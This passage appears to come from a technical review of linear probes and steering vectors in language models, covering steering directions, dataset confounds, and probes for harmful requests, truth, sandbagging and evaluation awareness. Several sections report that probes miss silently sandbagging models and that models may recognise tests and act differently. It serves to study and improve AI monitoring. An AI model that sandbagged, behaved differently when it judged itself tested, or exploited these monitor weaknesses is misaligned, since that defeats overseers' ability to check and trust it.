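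The formula approaches the same direction if we add a little independent noise, of variance τ², to each entry. Without it, the noise in both entries is identical and Σ can't be inverted. With it, Σ⁻¹a points along (1, −9/(9 + τ²)), which approaches (1, −1) as τ goes to 0.

An activation with c = −1 and n = 0.5 is (−0.5, 0.5). If the concept were present, with c = 1 and the same n, the activation would be (1.5, 0.5). Steering along the probe by adding (1, −1) instead gives (0.5, −0.5). The probe's score rises from −1 to +1, as intended, but h₁ moves only half as far as it should, and h₂ moves when it should stay still. This is the activation the model would have if c were 1 and n were −0.5. If n is another feature, such as how formal the text is, steering has changed that too.

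The discrepancy grows when the noise is weaker in h₂. If h₂ = 0.1n, the perfect probe is (1, −10), which is 84° from the pattern. Raising its score from −1 to +1 takes a step of about (0.02, −0.2), which moves h₁ only 1% as far as the concept would. Pushing along the probe until h₁ moves the full distance would shift h₂ by −20, although h₂ normally varies by about 0.3. No ordinary input produces such an activation, and the model's output may well become incoherent.

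The effect of steering also depends on what later layers compute. If they compute the same weighted sum as the probe, steering along the probe does change the value they use for the concept. Adding the pattern is safer because it reproduces the real average change in whatever weighted sum they compute.

### Concept vectors in image classifiers

Testing this in a real network requires knowing how the activations change when only the concept changes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this in image classifiers by making pairs of images that differed in one concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. The difference between the two images' activations gave the true direction for each pair.

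They compared two ways of estimating that direction from labelled images. The usual concept activation vector is a filter, consisting of the weights of a linear classifier. The pattern is the covariance between activations and labels, which for two classes again reduces to the difference in means. On three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image-recognition network, the pattern was closer to the true direction, although the filter separated the classes better. Rescaling the activations first brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

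A toy experiment in the same paper gives another reason why filters diverge. Pahde and colleagues multiplied the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000. The logistic-regression weight on it shrank in inverse proportion, because a smaller weight on the larger values gives the same output. The probe therefore gave relatively little weight to the coordinate along which the concept moved the data most.

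These are the clearest tests of the theory because the right answer was known. They are harder to repeat with text, because adding a concept to a sentence nearly always changes its wording in other ways too.

### Predicting and changing which instruction wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares several directions for the same distinction in a language model. It studies conflicts between the system prompt, where a developer sets rules, and the user's message. The system prompt might ask for JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for plain prose. The benchmark has 41 such pairs, and a program checks which instruction each response followed. Each pair is tested both ways, so each instruction appears in the system prompt half the time. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, although it followed the instructions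 over 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them.

The team trained three probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The difference in means reached 0.81 at its best layer. Multiplying that difference by the inverse covariance, which turns the pattern into the filter, gave 0.97. Logistic regression reached 0.92. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5.

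Chance is too low a baseline here, because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. A classifier that used only metadata (which conflict it was, how each instruction was phrased and which one was in the system prompt) reached 0.80. The filter's 0.97 is well above this, but the difference in means scores barely higher than the metadata classifier. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the three probes equivalent as classifiers, which overstates how well the difference in means performs.

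The three directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosines between them were:

- 0.022 between the difference in means and the filter
- 0.069 between the difference in means and logistic regression
- 0.296 between the filter and logistic regression

Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the difference in means was almost perpendicular to its own filter. This is consistent with the formula w = Σ⁻¹a if activations vary far more in some directions than in others. But the formula also implies that the filter and logistic regression should give similar directions, and their cosine was only 0.296. Noise probably explains some of the difference, since logistic regression had 5,000 examples for about 4,096 weights.

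The researchers tested steering on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each combination of direction and strength produced 768 responses. Steering can make the text incoherent. At one setting, compliance with the system prompt appeared to reach 27.6%, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. The researchers therefore measured compliance only among coherent responses.

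| Direction added at layer 12 | Compliance with the system prompt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.132 |
| Filter, which separated the classes best | 0.156 |
| Logistic regression on one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four logistic-regression probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic-regression probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

The filter separated the classes best at this layer, but steering with it barely changed compliance and caused refusals and repetition. A direction like (1, −10) in the example above would behave the same way. Steering with the average of the four single-conflict probes worked much better than steering with any one of them, possibly because each probe subtracts noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging shrinks those parts while keeping what the probes share. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for why a single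 probe trained on all four conflicts steered less well than the average, although the two directions were close. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the conflicts with the largest shifts in activation dominated that probe.

The study doesn't fully test the advice to steer with the pattern, because it didn't steer with the plain difference in means. The results behind the average of 0.530 were also uneven. Six of the eight arrangements exceeded 0.65, but JSON and tense each stayed near zero in one of their two arrangements. For these two conflicts, the direction may simply have favoured one format or tense, which would look like obedience when the system prompt asked for it. Lists and greetings responded in both arrangements, which is better evidence that the direction affects whose instruction the model follows. All the steering evidence comes from one model and these four conflicts.

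### When the difference in means fails too

The difference in means describes how activations change with the input. People usually steer a model to get a particular output, and a direction that tracks the input may not produce that output. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented things, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

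The model's usual response to invented places may explain this result. It made up an answer to about 70% of the invented questions, so if the direction makes the activations look more like those for an invented place, the model may make up answers more often. Galeone and colleagues also found that the direction picked up differences in how the prompts were built, so it may not have measured only the concept.

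They instead took a refusal direction from the model's output weights, which include one vector for each vocabulary item. Adding an item's vector to the activations makes the model more likely to output that item. This direction is the average vector for words such as "cannot" and "doesn't" minus the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". It detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7, and its cosine with the difference in means was −0.06, against a chance level of about 0.02.

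A second detection direction, built from the output vectors of cautious and confident opening words, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Similar values, up to 0.20, appeared in four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this small positive value as a stable property of such models. But "I" is a favoured word and "The" a disfavoured word in both lists, so some of the similarity comes from the choice of words.

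Tilting this detection direction 15° towards refusal raised refusals from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on questions with less obvious ones. It also caused one false refusal among 55 questions about real entities. There is little evidence that 15° is better than other angles, because it was chosen using only 20 invented and 20 real entities, and most angles did about equally well.

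In the same model, one direction both detected and changed another behaviour. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped the output in markdown code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. Subtracting the output vector for the fence from the one for an opening brace gave a direction that separated fenced from unfenced responses, and adding it at layers 20–25 removed the fences every time. Yet this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one built from activations in the two conditions. The cosine between the activation-based direction and the steering direction was low both where steering was easy and where it was hard, so it could not have predicted which behaviour would respond to steering.

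Some labels may have no direction that would help. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. From the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make the model answer correctly more often:

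- the weights of a probe
- the difference between the mean activations of successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe direction rescaled to suit the size of the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained adapters, one derived from a classifier, one trained to make the correct answer more likely, and one trained by reinforcement learning

All of the interventions changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate. The adapter trained with reinforcement learning improved its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size. The tests were small, and the steering directions came from earlier probes, not the one that scored 0.758.

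Kirin suspects that nothing in training connects these directions to outcomes. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly measures how hard the question is. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did (0.681 against 0.683). If so, changing the activations along the probe's direction may make a hard question's activations resemble an easy one's without supplying the missing steps of a proof.

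Steering does change correctness in other settings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correct answers on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used it to steer six models on the other 617. In every model, the learned direction beat the control directions by at least four percentage points. The direction was fitted with partial least squares, whose first component is the covariance between activations and labels (the pattern). The task may matter as much as the method, because a model that repeats a misconception may also have the correct answer available. The scoring was rough, though, because it counted words shared with the reference answers.

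### Whether a concept has one direction

These results are all compatible with each concept having a proper direction that a poor method fails to find. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions whether such directions exist. He trained a single steering vector v to produce four different behaviours, each at a different strength. Adding α₁v steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and adding α₂v steers it towards another. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

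Hewitt's vectors violate both parts of the linear representation hypothesis as Chris Olah of Anthropic described it in 2024. The two parts are that a feature's strength is the length of its vector and that features combine by addition.

Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes a linear probe's score at that layer by α(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector, so the score rises or falls steadily as α grows. The model behaves differently at one of the middle strengths than at weaker or stronger ones, but no linear probe at that layer can give a high score at that strength and low scores at both weaker and stronger ones.

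One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, and a search over thousands of numbers may well find vectors with odd properties that ordinary text never produces. He replies that an average of activations is an odd object too, that trained vectors steer better than differences in means, and that anyone who relies on a notion of naturalness should define it. That demand is fair. Even if the vectors are artificial, the experiments show that not every direction acts linearly, though Hewitt accepts that some may. It is unknown how often the directions people find with ordinary probes behave like his vectors.

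Successful steering would not identify a unique direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of steering vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. This can happen because adding any amount of a direction that the output doesn't respond to has no measurable effect. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the matching dictionary features and found that a vector can work without containing the matching feature.

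The phrase "the direction for truth" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the weights that best predict truth on some dataset, the average shift in activations between true and false statements, or a vector that makes the model label false statements as true. The weights are the least tied to the model because they depend on Σ, so prompts with different background variation would change the best probe even if the model represented truth exactly as before.

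### Directions that both detect and steer

In many cases one direction can both detect a concept and change it reasonably well, and that direction is often a difference in means. Marks and Tegmark tested this on truth in 2023. They prompted LLaMA-2 models to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements or subtracted it for true ones. In the table, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

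| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
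| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The results on the 13-billion-parameter model fit the theory well, since the difference in means had much larger effects despite its similar accuracy. Part of the gap comes from how far each direction pushed the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is the whole of a. For any other probe, it is only the part of a that lies along the probe's direction w, and its length is that of a multiplied by the cosine of the angle between a and w. On the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of probe worked when trained on the city statements, and logistic regression was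 slightly stronger at turning true into false.

The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about using steering as evidence, because a direction can change answers about truth without representing truth well. The direction in that row came from the likely and unlikely text, which had produced poor truth detectors, yet it changed many of the 13B model's answers. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they note that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements.

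Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran a much broader comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. For detection, the test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so steering that inserts the concept but ruins the text scores badly.

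Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. On steering, it beat sparse autoencoders but fell well short of prompting, which was the best method. The only method based on internal directions that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. It trains one vector for both purposes. The vector's dot product with the activations detects the concept, the detected strength determines how much of the vector to add, and training rewards the model for producing text that contains the concept. One direction can evidently serve for both detection and steering when it is trained for both, but a probe trained only to classify is not optimized for steering.

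Good separation between positive and negative activations can also help predict whether steering will work on a dataset. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better on datasets where the two groups of activations were further apart, and where the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. The average of these differences describes each pair well if they are similar, but may describe none of them if they vary widely. These findings don't contradict the instruction-conflict study, because they compare different datasets, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues were choosing among directions for the same dataset.

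A detector can also be used to change a model's behaviour through training, without being added to the activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a difference-in-means direction for harmfulness to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. They applied the direction to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of usefulness, the trained model was less harmful than models trained with continuously updated probes. The direction only has to detect harmful text here, because reinforcement learning determines how the model changes.

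## Probes that read format and wording

No training method protects a probe from a confound in its data. If every harmful request in a dataset is a command and every harmless one is a question, logistic regression and difference in means will both find a direction that separates commands from questions.

Confounds like this are common because researchers usually take the positive examples from one existing collection and the negative ones from another, and the collections differ in topic, length, layout and phrasing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested detectors of malicious prompts on 17 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for most of the datasets, the source determines the label. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

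An ordinary held-out test shares these confounds with the training data, so Fomin trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The usual test therefore overstated how well the probes generalise, but this experiment does not show what they were reading. To find out, researchers compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, rewrite the text, subtract the suspected property from the activations, or hide the tokens that give the label away.

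### Classifiers that see only the text

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the final layer's activation at the last token and was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On new datasets, they missed most of the harmful requests, catching 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections.

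Part of this collapse may come from the cut-off, since a probe can give all new prompts lower scores and still rank them fairly well. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another, although the AUROC on the second was still 0.67–0.84. But the cut-off can't explain everything Wang and colleagues found. One of their Gemma-3-27B probes flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

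They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on the original datasets was between 0.84 and 1.00, and mostly above 0.95. A probe's 98% accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that it reads anything beyond vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show that the probe reads vocabulary, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. However, probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94–98%, which hints that vocabulary may be enough.

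Text alone predicts the label much better on some tasks than on others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using weighted word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. A similar classifier in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.97, which was 0.01–0.08 below the activation probes. The gap was larger in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where probes predicted which capabilities a query would require. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings.

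Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a dataset that uses the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". On types of prompt they had not seen, probes on four models reached AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The probes must be using something that the text classifier could not extract from 450 prompts.

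*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information internal to the model if and only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This rule is a sensible minimum, but "if and only if" is too strong. As Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, the text already contains all the information in the activations, so a powerful enough text classifier would match any probe. Beating a classifier based on word counts shows that the model has made some information easier to extract, which might be harmfulness but might also be grammar or a typical sentence pattern. The rule also compares the text classifier with the probe at its best layer, which favours the probe if that layer is chosen using the same test data.

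The text classifier should also see all the text the model has seen. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes for a model's decision to intervene with a classifier trained on the prompt. The probes did modestly better before the model reasoned and substantially better afterwards. The paper concludes that reasoning adds information about the decision that the prompt does not provide. That is plausible, but a classifier that also read the model's written reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

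### Rewriting the text

Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes relied on phrasing by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the new requests as harmful, depending on the model and dataset.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing. For AdvBench, the share of requests the probes flagged fell from 74–79% to between 0.2% and 17%, so phrasing has a large effect on these probes. Individual words matter too, since the probes also raised false alarms on 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This fits with later work that traces a probe's inputs and finds features for particular words.

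However, Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the harmful requests. If the probes still flagged paraphrased harmful requests, they would be responding to harm as well as phrasing. If the probes classified them as harmless, the apparent recovery would mean only that the probes treat any text in GPT-4o's style as harmless. A complete design needs all four combinations of harmful or harmless content with original or new phrasing.

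The cleaned requests are also strange, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". A model may well treat this as a misspelling and still represent the harmful request. The probe would then be correctly detecting the model's interpretation, even though the request is labeled "harmless". When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify requests from the original datasets as safe or unsafe, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. They don't report this test for the cleaned requests, where it would have been most useful.

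### Subtracting format from the activations

Some confounds can't be removed by rewriting the text. Researchers can instead measure the confound for each example, predict the activations from it by regression, and train a new probe on the residuals. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether Qwen3-14B represents different types of reasoning differently.

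One study took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The deductive tasks, in which the conclusion follows from given rules, came from LogiQA. The inductive tasks, which require generalising from patterns, came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The abductive tasks came from αNLI, where the model chooses the better explanation for two observations. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a second probe identified the benchmark with the same accuracy.

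Let f be a list of each task's format features: which benchmark it came from, how many answer options it had, and how long the model's response was. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a matrix B that predicts the activation h from f and kept the residual

r = h − Bf

On the residuals, the probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, and guessing among three types gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

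But this result follows from the algebra. Each benchmark has its own entry in f, equal to 1 for its tasks and 0 for all others. Least-squares regression makes the residuals r uncorrelated with every entry of f, so the residuals of each benchmark's tasks average zero. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so the residuals of each type also average zero. To separate deductive tasks from the others, a probe would need w·r + b to be positive for every deductive task and negative for every other task. Averaging over the deductive tasks then gives b > 0, and averaging over the others gives b < 0, which is impossible. The loss of logistic regression is convex, and with equal class averages its slope is zero at w = 0, so the best probe has w = 0 and does not use the activations.

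Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves a small part of the averages in place, but the conclusion is practically the same. Suppose Qwen had a perfect "deduction" feature, equal to 1 on every LogiQA task and 0 elsewhere. The benchmark entries would predict it exactly, and the subtraction would remove it. The experiment would therefore have given chance accuracy whether or not the model represents types of reasoning.

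The paper concedes that including the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and leaves to future work the milder test of removing only option count and response length. Its other results don't fill the gap:

- With only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. Option count therefore can't explain everything, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary.
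- A classifier that saw only the option count scored 33.3%, which the paper treats as partial separation although it equals guessing. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so a properly fitted classifier should reach about 67%.
- Steering between types of reasoning did not clearly beat random directions, but the test used at most 15 tasks.

The study does show that the original 100% score is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning types, because a probe that recognised only the benchmark would score the same. Testing whether such representations exist requires different data, such as several types of reasoning within one benchmark, or each type drawn from several benchmarks. Subtracting the benchmark's effect would then leave some of the variation between types.

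In Fomin's data, the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those relevant to safety, so removing them also removes some safety-relevant information. Projecting out the dataset directions did not close the gap between results on the ordinary test and on unseen datasets, and neither did adversarial training, reweighting the examples or balancing the classes.

### Hiding the tokens that give the label away

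A text-only classifier shows whether the text alone is enough to predict the label, and hiding the revealing part of the text shows whether the probe relies on it. Researchers already hide such text when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, because the evaluation would overstate a monitor's ability if the output explicitly described what the model is doing.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied the same standard to probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. In these datasets, system prompts and the model's written reasoning can reveal the behaviour. Filtering out the tokens that reveal it lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

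The meaning of a drop like this depends on how the tokens are hidden. One option is to leave the text in the model's input but keep the probe from reading the activations at those positions. If the score falls, the probe was relying on those positions. If it doesn't, the probe may still be reading information from the hidden text, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other option is to delete the text from the input, which prevents copying but may also remove the behaviour. For example, if a model stops sandbagging once the instruction to sandbag is deleted, even a perfect detector should no longer flag it.

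The study's second experiment avoids this problem by using models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, so the behaviour was present without the textual evidence. For bias, the probes' AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

This is strong evidence that probes of this kind would miss a model that sandbags silently, which is the case that matters most for safety. It is weaker evidence that the activations contain no sign of silent sandbagging. Training a model to sandbag may produce a different internal state from telling it to, and a probe trained directly on the silent models might detect that state.

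### Whether evaluation-awareness probes read benchmark style

Models that can recognize a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as real use. Nearly all test prompts come from benchmarks, which look quite unlike ordinary users' messages, so these probes are especially at risk of detecting differences in format instead.

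In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe direction for Llama-3.3-70B from questions about whether the model was being evaluated, subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes". On a dataset of test-like and deployment-like prompts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They conclude that the probe is not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

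These baselines are too weak to support that conclusion. None of them uses the words in the prompts, and the team chose the probe's layer by its score on this same dataset. Their examples also suggest that the probe responds to style, since it misclassified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark questions. This can't come from training on labelled benchmarks, because the training questions included none, but the probe's direction may still overlap with a direction for benchmark style. That possibility affects a later result, in which the probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception tests as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues take this result as a sign that models may recognise the tests as artificial.

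*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* has a similar weakness. The prompts in each of its 16 training pairs differed only in whether they told the model that it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. But the test compared real conversations with prompts from an honesty benchmark, and the two sets differ in many other ways. The comparison with random directions can't rule out that the probe read style.

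Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with real users' prompts, which differ in both. Devbunova matched the two groups for length and added the missing combinations: users' prompts that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, mostly multiple-choice, and informal test prompts taken from the opening lines of conversations in a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the percentage of each group that the probes classified as evaluation.

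| Training data | Benchmark questions | Informal lines from a benchmark | Users' prompts | Users' prompts in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions and users' prompts | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe responded to the prompts' format rather than their register. Rewriting users' prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Rewriting can introduce confounds, however. Some of the rewritten prompts initially contained answers, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of them. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94–95%.

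Training on all four groups seems to fix the problem, and Devbunova concludes that the probe then learns the underlying concept. The evidence for this is weak because the test prompts came from the same four groups. The probe could succeed by recognising text that was originally a user's prompt, whatever its format. Its perfect score on the informal lines is also suspicious, because the first line of an ordinary dialogue need not contain any sign of a test. Neither probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, although both datasets consist of test prompts.

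The standard probe is also easier to defend than Devbunova allows. Benchmark format is good evidence that a prompt is a test, and a person who saw a user's question rewritten as multiple choice would probably think it was one. The rewritten question is still labeled "deployment" because of where it came from, which the model can't see. A probe that perfectly read the model's belief about being tested would therefore be scored as wrong whenever the model took one of these prompts for a test.

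The model seems to make the same mistake. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. On Devbunova's prompts, the best model's AUROC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491 because it called nearly everything in benchmark format an evaluation. We would expect this agreement if the probe read the model's belief, but also if the probe and the model's answer each depended on format separately.

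Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have a representation of testing that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on the original prompts of another dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of prompts it had not seen. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where rewriting reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. The probe must have read something that the rewriting did not change, but this could have been the topic, since the rewrites kept each prompt's meaning. Unlike Devbunova's rewrites, they also did not switch prompts between benchmark and conversational formats.

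To tell whether a probe detects a model's belief that it is being tested or only benchmark style, an experiment would have to keep the format fixed and change only what the prompt reveals about who is asking and why. If the probe detects the belief, its output should change with that information. It should also match the model's answer about whether it is being tested when the format suggests otherwise.

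### When dependence on wording is a fault

A language model learns what a user wants from the user's words, so any probe for harmful requests must depend on wording to some extent. This is a problem when the wording only happens to accompany harm in one dataset. A good probe should score different phrasings of a harmful request similarly and distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the same word. Wang and colleagues' probes fail badly at the second task, but they could not have learned it from their training data, because ordinary instruction data has no examples that show "kill" can be harmless.

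Tsatsos's probes had such examples, which helped to a limited extent. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the probes' lead over the text classifier shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. The probes flagged almost none of the ordinary instructions but 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so they evidently still respond to the appearance of harm.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that how varied a probe's training data must be depends on the concept. Checkervarty studied three probes on Gemma-3-27B, which detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Most of the test data for harmful replies paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that read only the topic would score at chance. Checkervarty trained each probe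 on one kind of conversation and tested it on the others. On real conversations, the typical AUROC was 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harmful replies and only 0.59 for following instructions.

A probe for high stakes that is trained on one kind of example generalizes almost fully to the others, but a probe for instruction-following needs training examples of each kind. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing, drifting off the subject or contradicting a source, and the activations for these failures may have little in common. Deception probes that respond to the topic of a conversation may also have been trained on too few kinds of example.

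Pooling more datasets is a weaker remedy than using matched pairs. Fomin trained probes on 16 datasets at a time, and they still lost at least 8 points on the dataset left out. If an added dataset contains only one class, the probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the class. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both members of a pair come from the same source.

Changing what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations can also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message to begin the response by classifying the input, and trained the probe on the last token of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training by up to about four points. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B.

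David and Fomin got nearly the same gain on Llama and Gemma when the instruction named the classes only "A" and "B", without mentioning harm. The gain therefore seems not to depend much on the model judging whether the request is harmful, although Wang and colleagues' models did this very well when asked. Preparing to classify seems to arrange the activations in a way that carries over better between datasets, but nobody has yet explained why. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe reads harmfulness.

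## What truth and deception probes respond to

A probe for truth or deception might mistakenly read a statement's wording or some other property. In most training data, a true statement is also one that the model believes, that an ordinary speaker would make, and that the model would endorse if asked. Researchers usually try to separate these properties by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another where they don't occur together.

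### What transfer to a new dataset can show

If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about Spanish words, it can't be reading only geography. It could still be reading anything that correlates with truth in both datasets, such as how plausible the text is.

Failure on a new dataset is harder to interpret. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes in the new dataset, and Σ the covariance within each class. For normally distributed activations, the gap d′ between the classes along a probe direction w, which determines the AUROC as in the sleeper-agent calculation, is

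d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

so the result depends on how the background varies as well as on whether w contains the right feature.

Suppose that in the training data true statements differ from false ones by an average of 2 units along a truth feature and 4 units along a style feature, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. The ideal probe has weights (1, 2) and an AUROC of 0.999. In a new dataset where style varies just as much but is unrelated to truth, its AUROC falls to about 0.62. In a third dataset where the styles of true and false statements are swapped, it falls to 0.03. The truth feature is present in all three datasets, and a probe that read only this feature would get 0.92 on each.

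Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore argue that failed transfer does not show that a shared truth direction is absent. To predict transfer, they compare two probes with a modified cosine,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

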